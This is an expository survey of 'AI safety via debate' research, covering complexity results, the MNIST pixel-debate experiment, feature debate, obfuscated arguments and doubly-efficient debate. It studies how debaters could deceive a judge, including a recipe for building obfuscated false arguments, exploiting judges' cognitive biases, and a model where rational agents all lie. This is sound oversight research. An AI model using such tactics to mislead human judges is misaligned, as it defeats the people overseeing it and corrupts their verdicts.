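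Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after any of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, although a full answer would have to compare every destination. That line is informative only if the agents are strong, because a strong Alice would have used any better defence of Alaska she had.

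Irving and colleagues base the method on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, will find approximate equilibria and stay near them instead of cycling between honesty and lying, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

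The hope about equilibria is a uniqueness claim, and it does not follow from the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. It would follow if an honest answer survived every attack and each lie lost to some reply that the opponent can find and the judge will accept. Even if lies are harder to tell than to refute on average, a few could have no refutation that the judge can follow, and an agent that maximises its chance of winning will look for those.

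Neither agent has to lie in this game, since both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues argue against rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, because nobody has an independent test of honesty and two agents with a shared reward could settle on falsehoods that sound consistent. With zero-sum payoffs, each agent gains by exposing the other's falsehoods.

### From alternating quantifiers to PSPACE

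To see how much a debate could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and let the agents have unlimited computing power. With no debate, $H(q)$ answers only the questions that $H$ can solve alone. With one agent that supplies a piece of evidence $x$, the answer is yes when $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ is true. This covers NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. A reply from an opponent adds a "for all", and each later statement adds another quantifier:

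$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots).$$

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. Chandra and colleagues had found the same correspondence for alternating machines. Irving and colleagues take the result from a textbook. A debate about a computer program shows why it holds.

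Let a program answer $q$ using $s$ bits of memory, where $s$ is polynomial in the length of $q$. The memory has only $2^s$ possible states, so a program that ever stops does so within $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that the program starts in state $c_0$ and reaches a particular accepting state after $2^s$ steps. (If it finishes early, let it wait there.) She names the state $m_1$ at the halfway point. Bob says which half, $h_1$, he thinks is wrong, and Alice names the midpoint of that half. After $s$ rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can run:

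$$\exists m_1\, \forall h_1\, \exists m_2\, \forall h_2 \cdots \exists m_s\, \forall h_s\; H(q, m_1, h_1, \ldots, m_s, h_s).$$

If Alice's claim is true, she names the true midpoints, so both halves are true whichever one Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can therefore always pick a false half, so the last step in dispute is also false. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can search the tree of possible debates one branch at a time.

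Arguing for the true side is therefore dominant, as in the older public games. But in the theorem, the designer can choose $H$ after seeing which problem needs solving, which isn't possible with human judges. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy partly for this reason. The halving trick also fails if the program's steps are random, because Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final state is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

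### Counting primes

Counting primes shows what happens to a false claim during a debate. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. Alice says seven, but the answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn she must split her count between the two halves of the current range, and Bob picks a half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
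|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the judge would notice if her halves didn't add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

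A debate over how many primes there are among the numbers of up to 100 bits takes 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and tests one number for primality. Counting the primes directly would take on the order of $2^{50}$ steps, about a million billion, with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite.

A challenger who checked one of the sixteen numbers at random would find Alice's false prime one time in sixteen. Bob finds it every time because he can work out the true count for every range she mentions, and the theorem depends on this ability. If he could not tell which half was wrong, he would have to guess each round. Against a liar who always keeps one half true, his chance of ending on the false number would again be $1/16$, or $2^{-100}$ for 100-bit numbers.

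### Why Nash equilibria

Irving and colleagues state their hope in terms of Nash equilibria instead of optimal play partly because they also want to consider debates in which both agents speak at the same time. In such debates, the best strategy may involve randomising, as in Matching Pennies, and backward induction no longer gives a best move at each point.

The other reason is that a model with limited capacity may be unable to use all the information it receives. Irving and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by letting each agent read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, so that the two become something like one agent competing against itself. Bob could then easily notice an intentional lie, but might still lack an argument against it that the judge could follow.

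Practical systems cannfind optimal plans or exact equilibria, so behaviour near equilibrium matters too. Irving and colleagues hope that agents near equilibrium will not mislead on purpose, even if they sometimes miss arguments, but they admit that this is far from a solid argument. Win-or-lose payoffs may even encourage deliberate misleading. A Go player who is behind starts risky fights because losing by a large margin is no worse than losing by a small one, and a debater who expects to lose has the same reason to try a misleading argument. A judge who gave scores between −1 and 1 could make such gambles less attractive, but would have to produce those scores rather than just pick a winner.

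### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues measured only debates about handwritten digits, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9. In each game, only the two debaters saw the image. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the judge decided from those pixels alone. Debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about their values.

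The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It identified 48.2 percent of digits correctly from four pixels and 59.4 percent from six. The researchers then kept the judge fixed, since training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the debate. The debaters needed no training and planned their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many possible continuations, using 10,000 trials per move.

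The researchers had one player argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. In the version with precommitment, the liar named its digit before either player revealed a pixel, and the judge chose only between the two named digits. The liar could still pick its best lie, because the researchers ran a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar.

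The honest player won this often:

| Pixels | Who starts | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

In all four comparisons, the honest player did better when the liar went first. The difference was about 3 percentage points with precommitment. Without precommitment, it was 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six.

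Irving and colleagues explain the advantage of going second by strategy stealing. Suppose the honest player has a plan that wins when it starts. If the liar starts instead, the honest player can ignore the liar's latest pixel at every turn and choose the pixel that its plan would have called for without it. By the end, the same pixels are on display as in a game that the plan wins, and the judge does not care in what order they appeared. The same argument works for the liar. In symbols, it is the inequality

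$$\max_x \min_y g(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x g(x,y),$$

since a player who has seen more can always act as if it had seen less. (One loose end is that the plan may call for a pixel that the opponent has just revealed, and an extra pixel is not always harmless.) In Go the opposite happens, because a stone that lands first changes what the other player can do.

Precommitment adds a move at the start of the game, in which the liar fixes its answer but not its choice of pixels. The commitment order stays the same. Precommitment hurts the liar because the honest player learns which lie to refute. If the liar says that a 4 is a 9, the honest player can look for the pixels that best separate a 4 from a 9. Without precommitment, the same few pixels have to rule out nine digits at once, and the liar can switch from one wrong digit to another as the pixels appear. The honest player then needs a single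 plan that is good against every lie, rather than a good plan for each one.

Averaged over which player starts, debate with precommitment raised the judge's accuracy over random pixels from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six. Some of this gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. Without precommitment, the averages were 59.7 and 74.4 percent, and with four pixels and the honest player starting, debate beat random pixels by less than 3 points. But an opponent trying to deceive the judge chose half of the debate pixels.

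Irving and colleagues say that an honest win shows that honesty is the optimal strategy, but this applies only to the image being debated. Each image is a separate game of perfect information, so with perfect play either the honest player or the liar always wins. With six pixels and precommitment, the liar won on about one image in nine. Because the search was imperfect, the honest player may have had a winning strategy in some of these games. In the rest, lying was the optimal strategy. Most of the successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because players could not reveal black pixels. This rule prevented an honest player from showing that a 5 is not an 8 by revealing black where an 8 would be white.

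### Three remedies for turn order

An advantage for one seat is easy to measure, and Irving and colleagues propose three ways to remove it.

Simultaneous statements make the game symmetric straight away, but the agents may have to randomise, which could make the game noisier and harder to learn. Each debater also replies to the other one round late, so neither can answer a false statement made in the last round.

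In the mirrored version, the agents debate the question twice, swapping places in between, and the judge decides who did better overall. The agents still take turns making statements and replying, but the judge has twice as much to read. This version seems the safest of the three for a machine judge but the least attractive for a busy human.

The last remedy is based on *komi*, the points that Go players give to whoever moves second. It needs a graded score, but most judges only name a winner. Irving and colleagues note that noisy verdicts could replace a score if the noise is large compared with the advantage. Someone would also have to estimate the right compensation, which the MNIST results suggest can vary with the rules from about 3 points to 17.

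Later experiments with language models give conflicting evidence on whether any remedy is necessary. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran sequential debates between four models, with a weaker model as judge. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The debates were about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer, and speaking last may matter more on such questions.

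All three remedies make the contest fair to the players, but both players can still lie, or have the same chance of winning with the same wrong answer.

### Debate as a matrix of answers

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gave the first detailed model of how the debaters choose their answers. A debate game starts with a world $w$, drawn at random from a known distribution. Only the debaters see $w$. They choose answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time, then take turns making arguments. The judge performs one experiment to learn something about the world and gives the debaters payoffs that add up to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome. A function $\tau$ measures how far any answer is from the truth, and the *debate error* is the value of $\tau$ for the outcome.

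Once the answers are in, the rest is a zero-sum game with perfect information. It has a value $v(a_1,a_2)$, the payoff that debater 1 gets if both argue as well as possible. The debaters can work this out in advance, so the argument phase shrinks to a number, and choosing an answer becomes a game with one row and one column for each possible answer. If a coin toss decides who argues first and the judge treats both debaters alike, swapping the answers swaps the payoffs:

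$$v(a_2,a_1) = -v(a_1,a_2).$$

With one true answer and one false one, debater 1's payoffs are:

| | Debater 2: true | Debater 2: false |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1: true | 0 | $x$ |
| Debater 1: false | $-x$ | 0 |

Both debaters give the true answer if $x$ is positive, because it beats the false one, and the false answer if $x$ is negative. The game's value is 0 in either case, as in every symmetric zero-sum game, so the value doesn't show whether the debaters answer truthfully. That depends on the sign of $x$, which the arguments and the judge determine.

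Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting in a world if every Nash equilibrium there leads to an outcome with no error, and $\epsilon$-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds $\epsilon$. Both definitions require uniqueness in the sense used earlier, and the second tolerates an error of up to $\epsilon$.

### Feature debate

To find out when $x$ has the right sign, they study a stripped-down version modelled on the MNIST game. The world is an endless list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1. Each argument reveals one feature, truthfully, and each debater makes $N$ arguments. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on the revealed features, ending with an expected value $\hat f$. The judge does not, however, take into account that the debaters chose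 which features to reveal. Debater 1 then receives

$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

so being close to the judge's final belief pays, and so does the other debater being far from it.

When the answers differ, one debater wants $\hat f$ to end up high and the other wants it low. Let $L$ be the final belief if the debater who wants it low argues second, and $R$ the final belief if the debater who wants it high does. Then $L \le R$, by the same inequality as in strategy stealing. Since a coin decides the order, debater 1's average payoff is

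$$\tfrac12\big(|L-a_2| - |L-a_1|\big) + \tfrac12\big(|R-a_2| - |R-a_1|\big).$$

Write $d(a)$ for the distance from an answer $a$ to the interval from $L$ to $R$, which is zero if $a$ lies inside it. For every $a$, $|L-a| + |R-a| = (R-L) + 2d(a)$. The average payoff therefore simplifies to

$$d(a_2) - d(a_1).$$

Whatever the other debater does, each debater does best by giving any answer between $L$ and $R$, and the equilibrium answers are exactly those in this interval. The true answer $f(w)$ is optimal if it lies in the interval, and every equilibrium is honest only if $L$ and $R$ both equal $f(w)$.

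This is guaranteed when $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater alone can then reveal all of them and the judge learns the truth. The guarantee no longer holds when $f$ depends on $N+1$ features.

Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the first ten are all 1. In the actual world they are, so the right answer is 1. Each debater has five arguments. The debater arguing for 1 reveals five of the ten, and the other reveals five irrelevant features. The judge then assigns probability $1/32$ to the remaining five all being 1. The order of speaking makes no difference, so $L = R = 1/32$. Both debaters therefore answer $1/32$, the only equilibrium answer, and the error is $31/32$. If features can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the judge assigns probability 0 to an unseen feature being exactly 1, and Kovařík and Carey show that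 a single missing argument then produces the largest possible error.

The judge in the theorem that debate can decide anything in PSPACE would handle the same question in one move. The honest debater claims that all ten features are 1 and wins unless the opponent shows a feature that is 0. That judge treats a failure to produce a counterexample as decisive, whereas Kovařík and Carey's judge sees five irrelevant features and learns nothing from the opponent's failure to show a zero. The two judges therefore reward different answers, even though the world and the debaters' knowledge are the same.

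Asking whether an odd number of features equal 1 is difficult for a different reason. A judge with no reason to favour 0 or 1 stays at one half until the last relevant feature is revealed. With $N+1$ relevant features, either debater can keep the judge there by revealing none of them, so both answer one half and are wrong by one half in every world. A debater can also stall by revealing a feature that looks like a serious problem until the opponent uses a turn to reveal the feature that explains it away.

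### What the last word can reveal

Feature debate also gives an exact measure of the advantage of arguing last. If the debaters give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ between $L$ and $R$, whoever argues last gains $|a_1 - a_2|$. This gain can be as large as $R-L$, in which case some equilibrium answer must be wrong by at least half that amount, because the true answer can't be close to both $L$ and $R$. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend reversing the order as a test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The MNIST game does much better on this test with precommitment than without it.

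The test catches only one kind of failure. In the ten-feature example, reversing the order changes nothing, even though the answer is almost as wrong as it can be.

If the speaking order were fixed instead of decided by a coin toss, choosing answers would become a version of Matching Pennies. The debater who argues first would lose $|a_1-a_2|$ and so want the two answers to agree, while the debater who argues last would want them far apart. In equilibrium, the last debater would pick $L$ or $R$ with equal probability. Tossing a coin for the speaking order therefore affects the debaters' answers as well as fairness.

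Kovařík and Carey also look for kinds of question on which debate behaves better. In one kind, every argument is independent evidence for or against a claim. Independent pieces of evidence add up when belief is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. Each debater presents its $N$ strongest arguments, the order does not matter, and there is a single equilibrium answer.

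A single equilibrium answer can still be far from the truth. Suppose the judge starts undecided, with log-odds of 0. Ten arguments support the claim, each adding 1 to the log-odds, and two oppose it, each subtracting 3. All the evidence together gives $10 - 6 = 4$, or a probability of about 98 percent. If each debater can present only two arguments, the judge ends at $2 - 6 = -4$, or about 2 percent, so both debaters give that answer in equilibrium. More time would fix the problem in this example, since the side with many small arguments could eventually present them all.

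They get a firmer guarantee when later features matter less and less. Let each argument reveal one binary digit of one feature, and let $f$ change by at most $K\cdot 2^{-i}$ when feature $i$ moves across its whole range. A debater who wants to inform the judge can then spend its arguments on the digits that matter most. By the calculation in Kovařík and Carey's proof, after $n(n+1)/2$ arguments from each side the error is at most

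$$K\,\frac{n+2}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

With 55 arguments each ($n=10$), this is less than 0.6 percent of $K$, even if $f$ depends on infinitely many features. The result is useful mainly as a model of what one would need to know about real arguments, such as how much the fortieth consideration in a policy debate can matter, which few people could say in advance.

### A unique value can belong to the wrong answer

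Von Neumann's theorem shows that every finite zero-sum game has a value, even if the judge is foolish, so having a value doesn't ensure that the winning debater is right. That depends on what the debaters can say and how the judge responds.

If debaters can say anything without penalty, the link may be missing. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a judge who picks the best way to interpret two such debaters and then faces the worst equilibrium between them. This judge errs as often as one with no debate. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information because the senders want to persuade rather than inform. The judge has some protection in the MNIST game and in feature debate, because debaters can select pixels or features but cannot falsify them.

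Human judges may also respond to things unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories in which the culprit was known. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. The study kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary debates, although a debater trained to win would also look for passages that sway judges. The data could not establish an effect for any single bias.

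*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that even agents that reason perfectly can all give a false answer. In its model, agents answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. The true answer is slightly easier to support, so it wins ties. Otherwise the answer with more supporters wins, and those supporters have equal chances of the prize. Each agent also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong. Two agents both tell the truth, but three all lie. If the first two disagree, the third has a half chance of the prize whichever it joins, so its slight preference makes it choose the false answer. The second agent foresees this and lies, and so does the first. Backward induction gives a single outcome in both games. The model is small and its dishonest case has three players, but it shows that a small change can turn a unique equilibrium from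 honest to dishonest.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how to design the judge's rule in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. The judge announces in advance each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. In each state of the world, this rule creates a zero-sum game between the debaters, and the judge's error is the probability that the debater who should lose wins when both play optimally. Deciding whether a rule with no error exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

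In their example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has helped or hurt productivity. One has 32 historical cases on her side and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so if the politician tosses a coin whenever all the cases check out, the game has a unique value in which each economist wins half the time. Suppose the politician instead announces a preference for countries whose names have seven letters. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify. This game also has a unique value, which on average favours the economist with more evidence.

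## Debaters with limited computing power (2020 to 2023)

Even with a perfect judge, a debater can lose while defending the truth because it cannot find the winning reply. The 2018 theorem rules this out by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. In the debate about counting primes, for example, Bob could always tell which half of the range held Alice's error. Real systems have limited computing power, and as Li and colleagues point out, finding the flawed part of an argument can take far more computation than producing the argument did. Honesty still wins under optimal play, but this does not predict how debaters who cannot play optimally will fare.

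### A flaw that neither debater can find

For any odd prime $p$, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This proves that 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself, without revealing that 7 is one. Refinements such as the Miller-Rabin test quickly settle whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number if it is the product of two large, random, secret primes, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

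Suppose Alice claims that a number $x$ of this kind is prime. A composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that range into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Together the 1,000 claims imply that $x$ is prime, and exactly one is false. Both debaters can run the primality test, so both know that one of the claims is false, but Bob can't identify it without knowing roughly where the factor lies. If he guesses an interval, Alice divides it into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. If she chooses the intervals so that each is about equally likely to contain the factor, Bob's chance of guessing correctly two rounds in a row is about one in a million. The debate eventually reaches a single number, and the judge can check with one division whether it is a factor of $x$. It almost certainly isn't, so Alice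 wins.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps and so few flaws that neither can locate one. Barnes and Christiano don't think the primality example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality, so nobody should expect Bob to find the flaw even if there is one. They worry more about arguments that are harder to recognize as obfuscated.

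They also give a recipe for producing such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, the liar picks a statement $P$ that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both $P$ and "$P$ implies $F$". Either $P$ is false, or $P$ is true and "$P$ implies $F$" is false, because $F$ is false. Defending each assertion in the same way with a fresh statement produces four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. This is the four-sub-claim game, except that the liar doesn't know where the flaw is either. Ten layers produce 1,024 sub-claims, only one of them false. Letting Bob read Alice's internal activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would not help him, because Alice does not have the information he needs.

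### What the human debates showed

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. Their first judges, recruited online, often judged poorly. Later judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debate questions were too hard for them to settle alone.

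The debates exposed several other tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with them. To counter debaters who shift the meaning of their words, for example, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made an earlier statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since. They also changed the payoffs, scoring forecasts with a proper scoring rule, the device that Azar and Micali had used to pay Merlin. If the more accurate forecast simply won, then for an event with a 98 percent chance of happening, a liar who said 99.99 percent would beat an honest debater who said 98 percent 98 percent of the time.

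They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every sub-claim. Honest arguments were not obviously different. Two that they laid out had 20 or 30 sub-claims, with much still to expand. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single sub-claim. They thought this was probably an unreasonable requirement.

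In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks looks fine. One debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere. The protocol is not sound if the judge accepts such arguments unless someone produces a flaw, and not complete if the judge rejects them.

This evidence consists of worked examples, not win rates. According to the discussion below the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. It was also harder to tell how much obfuscation helped in free-form debates, where liars had plenty of easier tricks. The examples do show that people can construct these arguments in ordinary language, without cryptography.

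Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only when a random search of an argument would find a flaw if it had one. The argument must therefore be short enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps do. They think debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of polynomial length that a randomised algorithm can check quickly. They had hoped debate could reach PSPACE, or even NEXP with cross-examination.

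### Which claims about honesty fail

With unlimited computing power, Bob has a strategy that beats every false argument. This guarantee is the first thing to fail when his computing power is limited. The strategy still exists mathematically, but the best known strategies he can compute catch Alice's 1,000 intervals only about once in a thousand tries.

The other three claims then depend on how reliably a true argument wins. In the four-sub-claim game, no equilibrium is honest if a true argument wins less than 3/4 of the time, because a liar can win that often. With $n$ equally suspicious sub-claims, the threshold rises to $1 - 1/n$, or 0.999 for a thousand. Below that threshold, lying beats honesty against every challenge Bob can compute, so honesty is not dominant and no equilibrium is honest. If true arguments always win, honesty is still dominant and the only equilibrium strategy, but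 with a thousand sub-claims a liar loses only one game in a thousand, so the incentive to be honest might easily be too weak to affect training.

For any particular $x$, there is a fast program that would let Bob always pick the right interval, because the secret factor could be written into it. But no known fast program works for every $x$. A useful definition of honest play therefore has to require a single strategy that works across a whole family of games.

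### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a debate as doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

They describe a task as a program $M$, which might be a page of instructions in plain English. One of their examples asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so $M$ can send yes-or-no questions to an *oracle* $\mathcal{O}$, a black box that represents human judgement and returns an answer in one step.

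In the model, the debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. In practice, only the judge's queries take up human time, because a person has to answer them. When a debater makes a query, it predicts what a person would say, using what it has learned in training.

This assumes that the debaters predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption may overestimate their ability. It also defines honesty narrowly, as reporting what people would say. If people consistently overlook some kind of statistical error, an answer that overlooks it too is correct under the theorem.

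Treating people as a black box also rules out the most powerful methods for checking a single prover. The theorem that one prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE does not hold in general for computations that consult a black box. Two competing debaters avoid this problem because one can show the judge exactly where the other went wrong.

For each input $x$, the judge's procedure $V$ defines a separate game, $G(V,x)$. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Their strategies are programs that can query $\mathcal{O}$. Alice's payoff is the probability that $V$ outputs 1, meaning "yes", and Bob's is the probability that it doesn't. Let $S$ be the set of inputs for which "yes" is correct. A protocol provides one honest program $A$ for Alice and one honest program $B$ for Bob, both of which must work on every input. With thresholds $1 \ge c > \tfrac12 > s \ge 0$,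 the requirements are:

- Completeness: if $x \in S$, then $\Pr[V=1] \ge c$ when Alice plays $A$, whatever program $B'$ Bob plays.
- Soundness: if $x \notin S$, then $\Pr[V=1] \le s$ when Bob plays $B$, whatever program $A'$ Alice plays.

The programs $A$ and $B$ must run within a stated time limit, but $A'$ and $B'$ can take as long as they like.

### One written run and one disputed step

If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, a very simple protocol achieves $c=1$ and $s=0$:

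1. Alice writes out a complete run of $M$ on $x$, with one entry for each of its $T$ steps, ending in "yes". Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

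If the right answer is "yes", Alice can write the true run, and Bob has no wrong step to name. If the right answer is "no", her run must contain a mistake, so Bob runs $M$ himself and names the first entry that differs from his own.

Suppose $M$ inspects five studies and answers "yes" if fewer than two have clear flaws. Studies 2 and 4 have clear flaws, so the correct answer is "no". Alice records study 4 as sound, counts one flawed study and concludes "yes". Her count matches her entries, so Bob would lose if he disputed the count. To win, he has to name the entry for study 4, which he can find because checking each entry takes him one step.

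Alice can't use the interval trick here, since everyone has agreed on $M$ beforehand. If $M$ is a primality test, she has to write out that test, and Bob can repeat every line of it. If $M$ instead tries every possible factor, neither debater can finish running it.

The honest debater needs time proportional to $T \log T$, slightly more than it takes to run $M$ once. If $M$ takes a million steps and 10,000 of them need human judgement, the debaters predict all 10,000 answers and a person gives at most one. The halving debate from the PSPACE theorem is also doubly efficient when the run is short enough for Bob to repeat.

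### A guarantee in every game

The theorem guarantees that, on every input, the player arguing the true side has an efficient program that secures its payoff against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. This program does not depend on the opponent's strategy, so the honest player could commit to it first, or publish its weights, and still secure the same payoff.

With $c=1$ and $s=0$, dominance also follows, because the honest player gets the highest payoff in the game. Uniqueness follows too, at least for the player with the true side. If "yes" is correct, every run Alice writes in a Nash equilibrium is correct throughout, for the same reason that the claimant in the four-sub-claim game had to be honest. If "no" is correct, Bob's equilibrium strategy must catch every false run Alice might write, or she would switch to one he misses.

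This does not make Alice honest when the right answer is "no". Conceding earns her nothing, and neither does a false run against an honest Bob. But a false run can win against a careless Bob, so lying weakly dominates conceding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that after training, users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Users then depend on Bob to play the strategy that the theorem shows he has.

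### When people give different answers

People disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each. The program $M$ then has to reach the right answer more than 2/3 of the time. Irving and colleagues had left this problem of random steps open.

Tiny errors can accumulate in such a program. Suppose $M$ outputs "yes" only if 1,000 separate judgements are all "yes", each with probability 0.9996. It then outputs "yes" about 67 percent of the time. If every probability falls by a tenth of a percentage point, that figure drops to about 25 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require $M$ to be *$K$-Lipschitz*, meaning that shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than about $K\delta$. In this example, $K$ would have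 to be in the hundreds.

At each step of the debate:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the next entry is 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds them, drops any whole part, and writes 1 if the result is at most $\hat p$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute $\hat p$. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to $\hat p$.

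If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it. The sum of the two random numbers is evenly spread over the range as long as at least one debater picks its number fairly, so a cheating debater can't steer the outcome. Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would say a caffeine study has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks people and checks whether about three-quarters say so.

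This protocol achieves $c = 3/5$ and $s = 2/5$. Since the side with the truth wins more than half the time, the judge can run the debate repeatedly and accept the majority result. After 101 runs, the majority is correct about 98 percent of the time.

This version keeps the guarantee, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose "yes" is correct and $M$ outputs it 2/3 of the time. An honest Alice wins about 2/3 of the time against a Bob who never objects. She would win every time by claiming that the last entry is 1 with certainty, so honesty is not her best reply to this Bob. Even in equilibrium, she can shift her estimates in her own favour by less than the judge's tolerance, but the Lipschitz condition keeps the effect on the verdict small. Because the game is zero-sum, the verdict is still right at least 3/5 of the time in every Nash equilibrium. All equilibria therefore favour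 the same side, but their messages are no longer unique.

The number of questions for the judge does not grow with the length of the run, but it does grow with $K^2$, and the constant factor is huge. With $K=1$, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants for the proof, not for practical use, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

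### The whole argument has to be written out

Bob can find the mistake because Alice has had to write down every step in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later work on prover-estimator debate that a system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. If each claim rests on ten sub-claims and the argument goes six levels deep, Alice has to produce a million claims at the bottom level, even though the judge checks only one of them.

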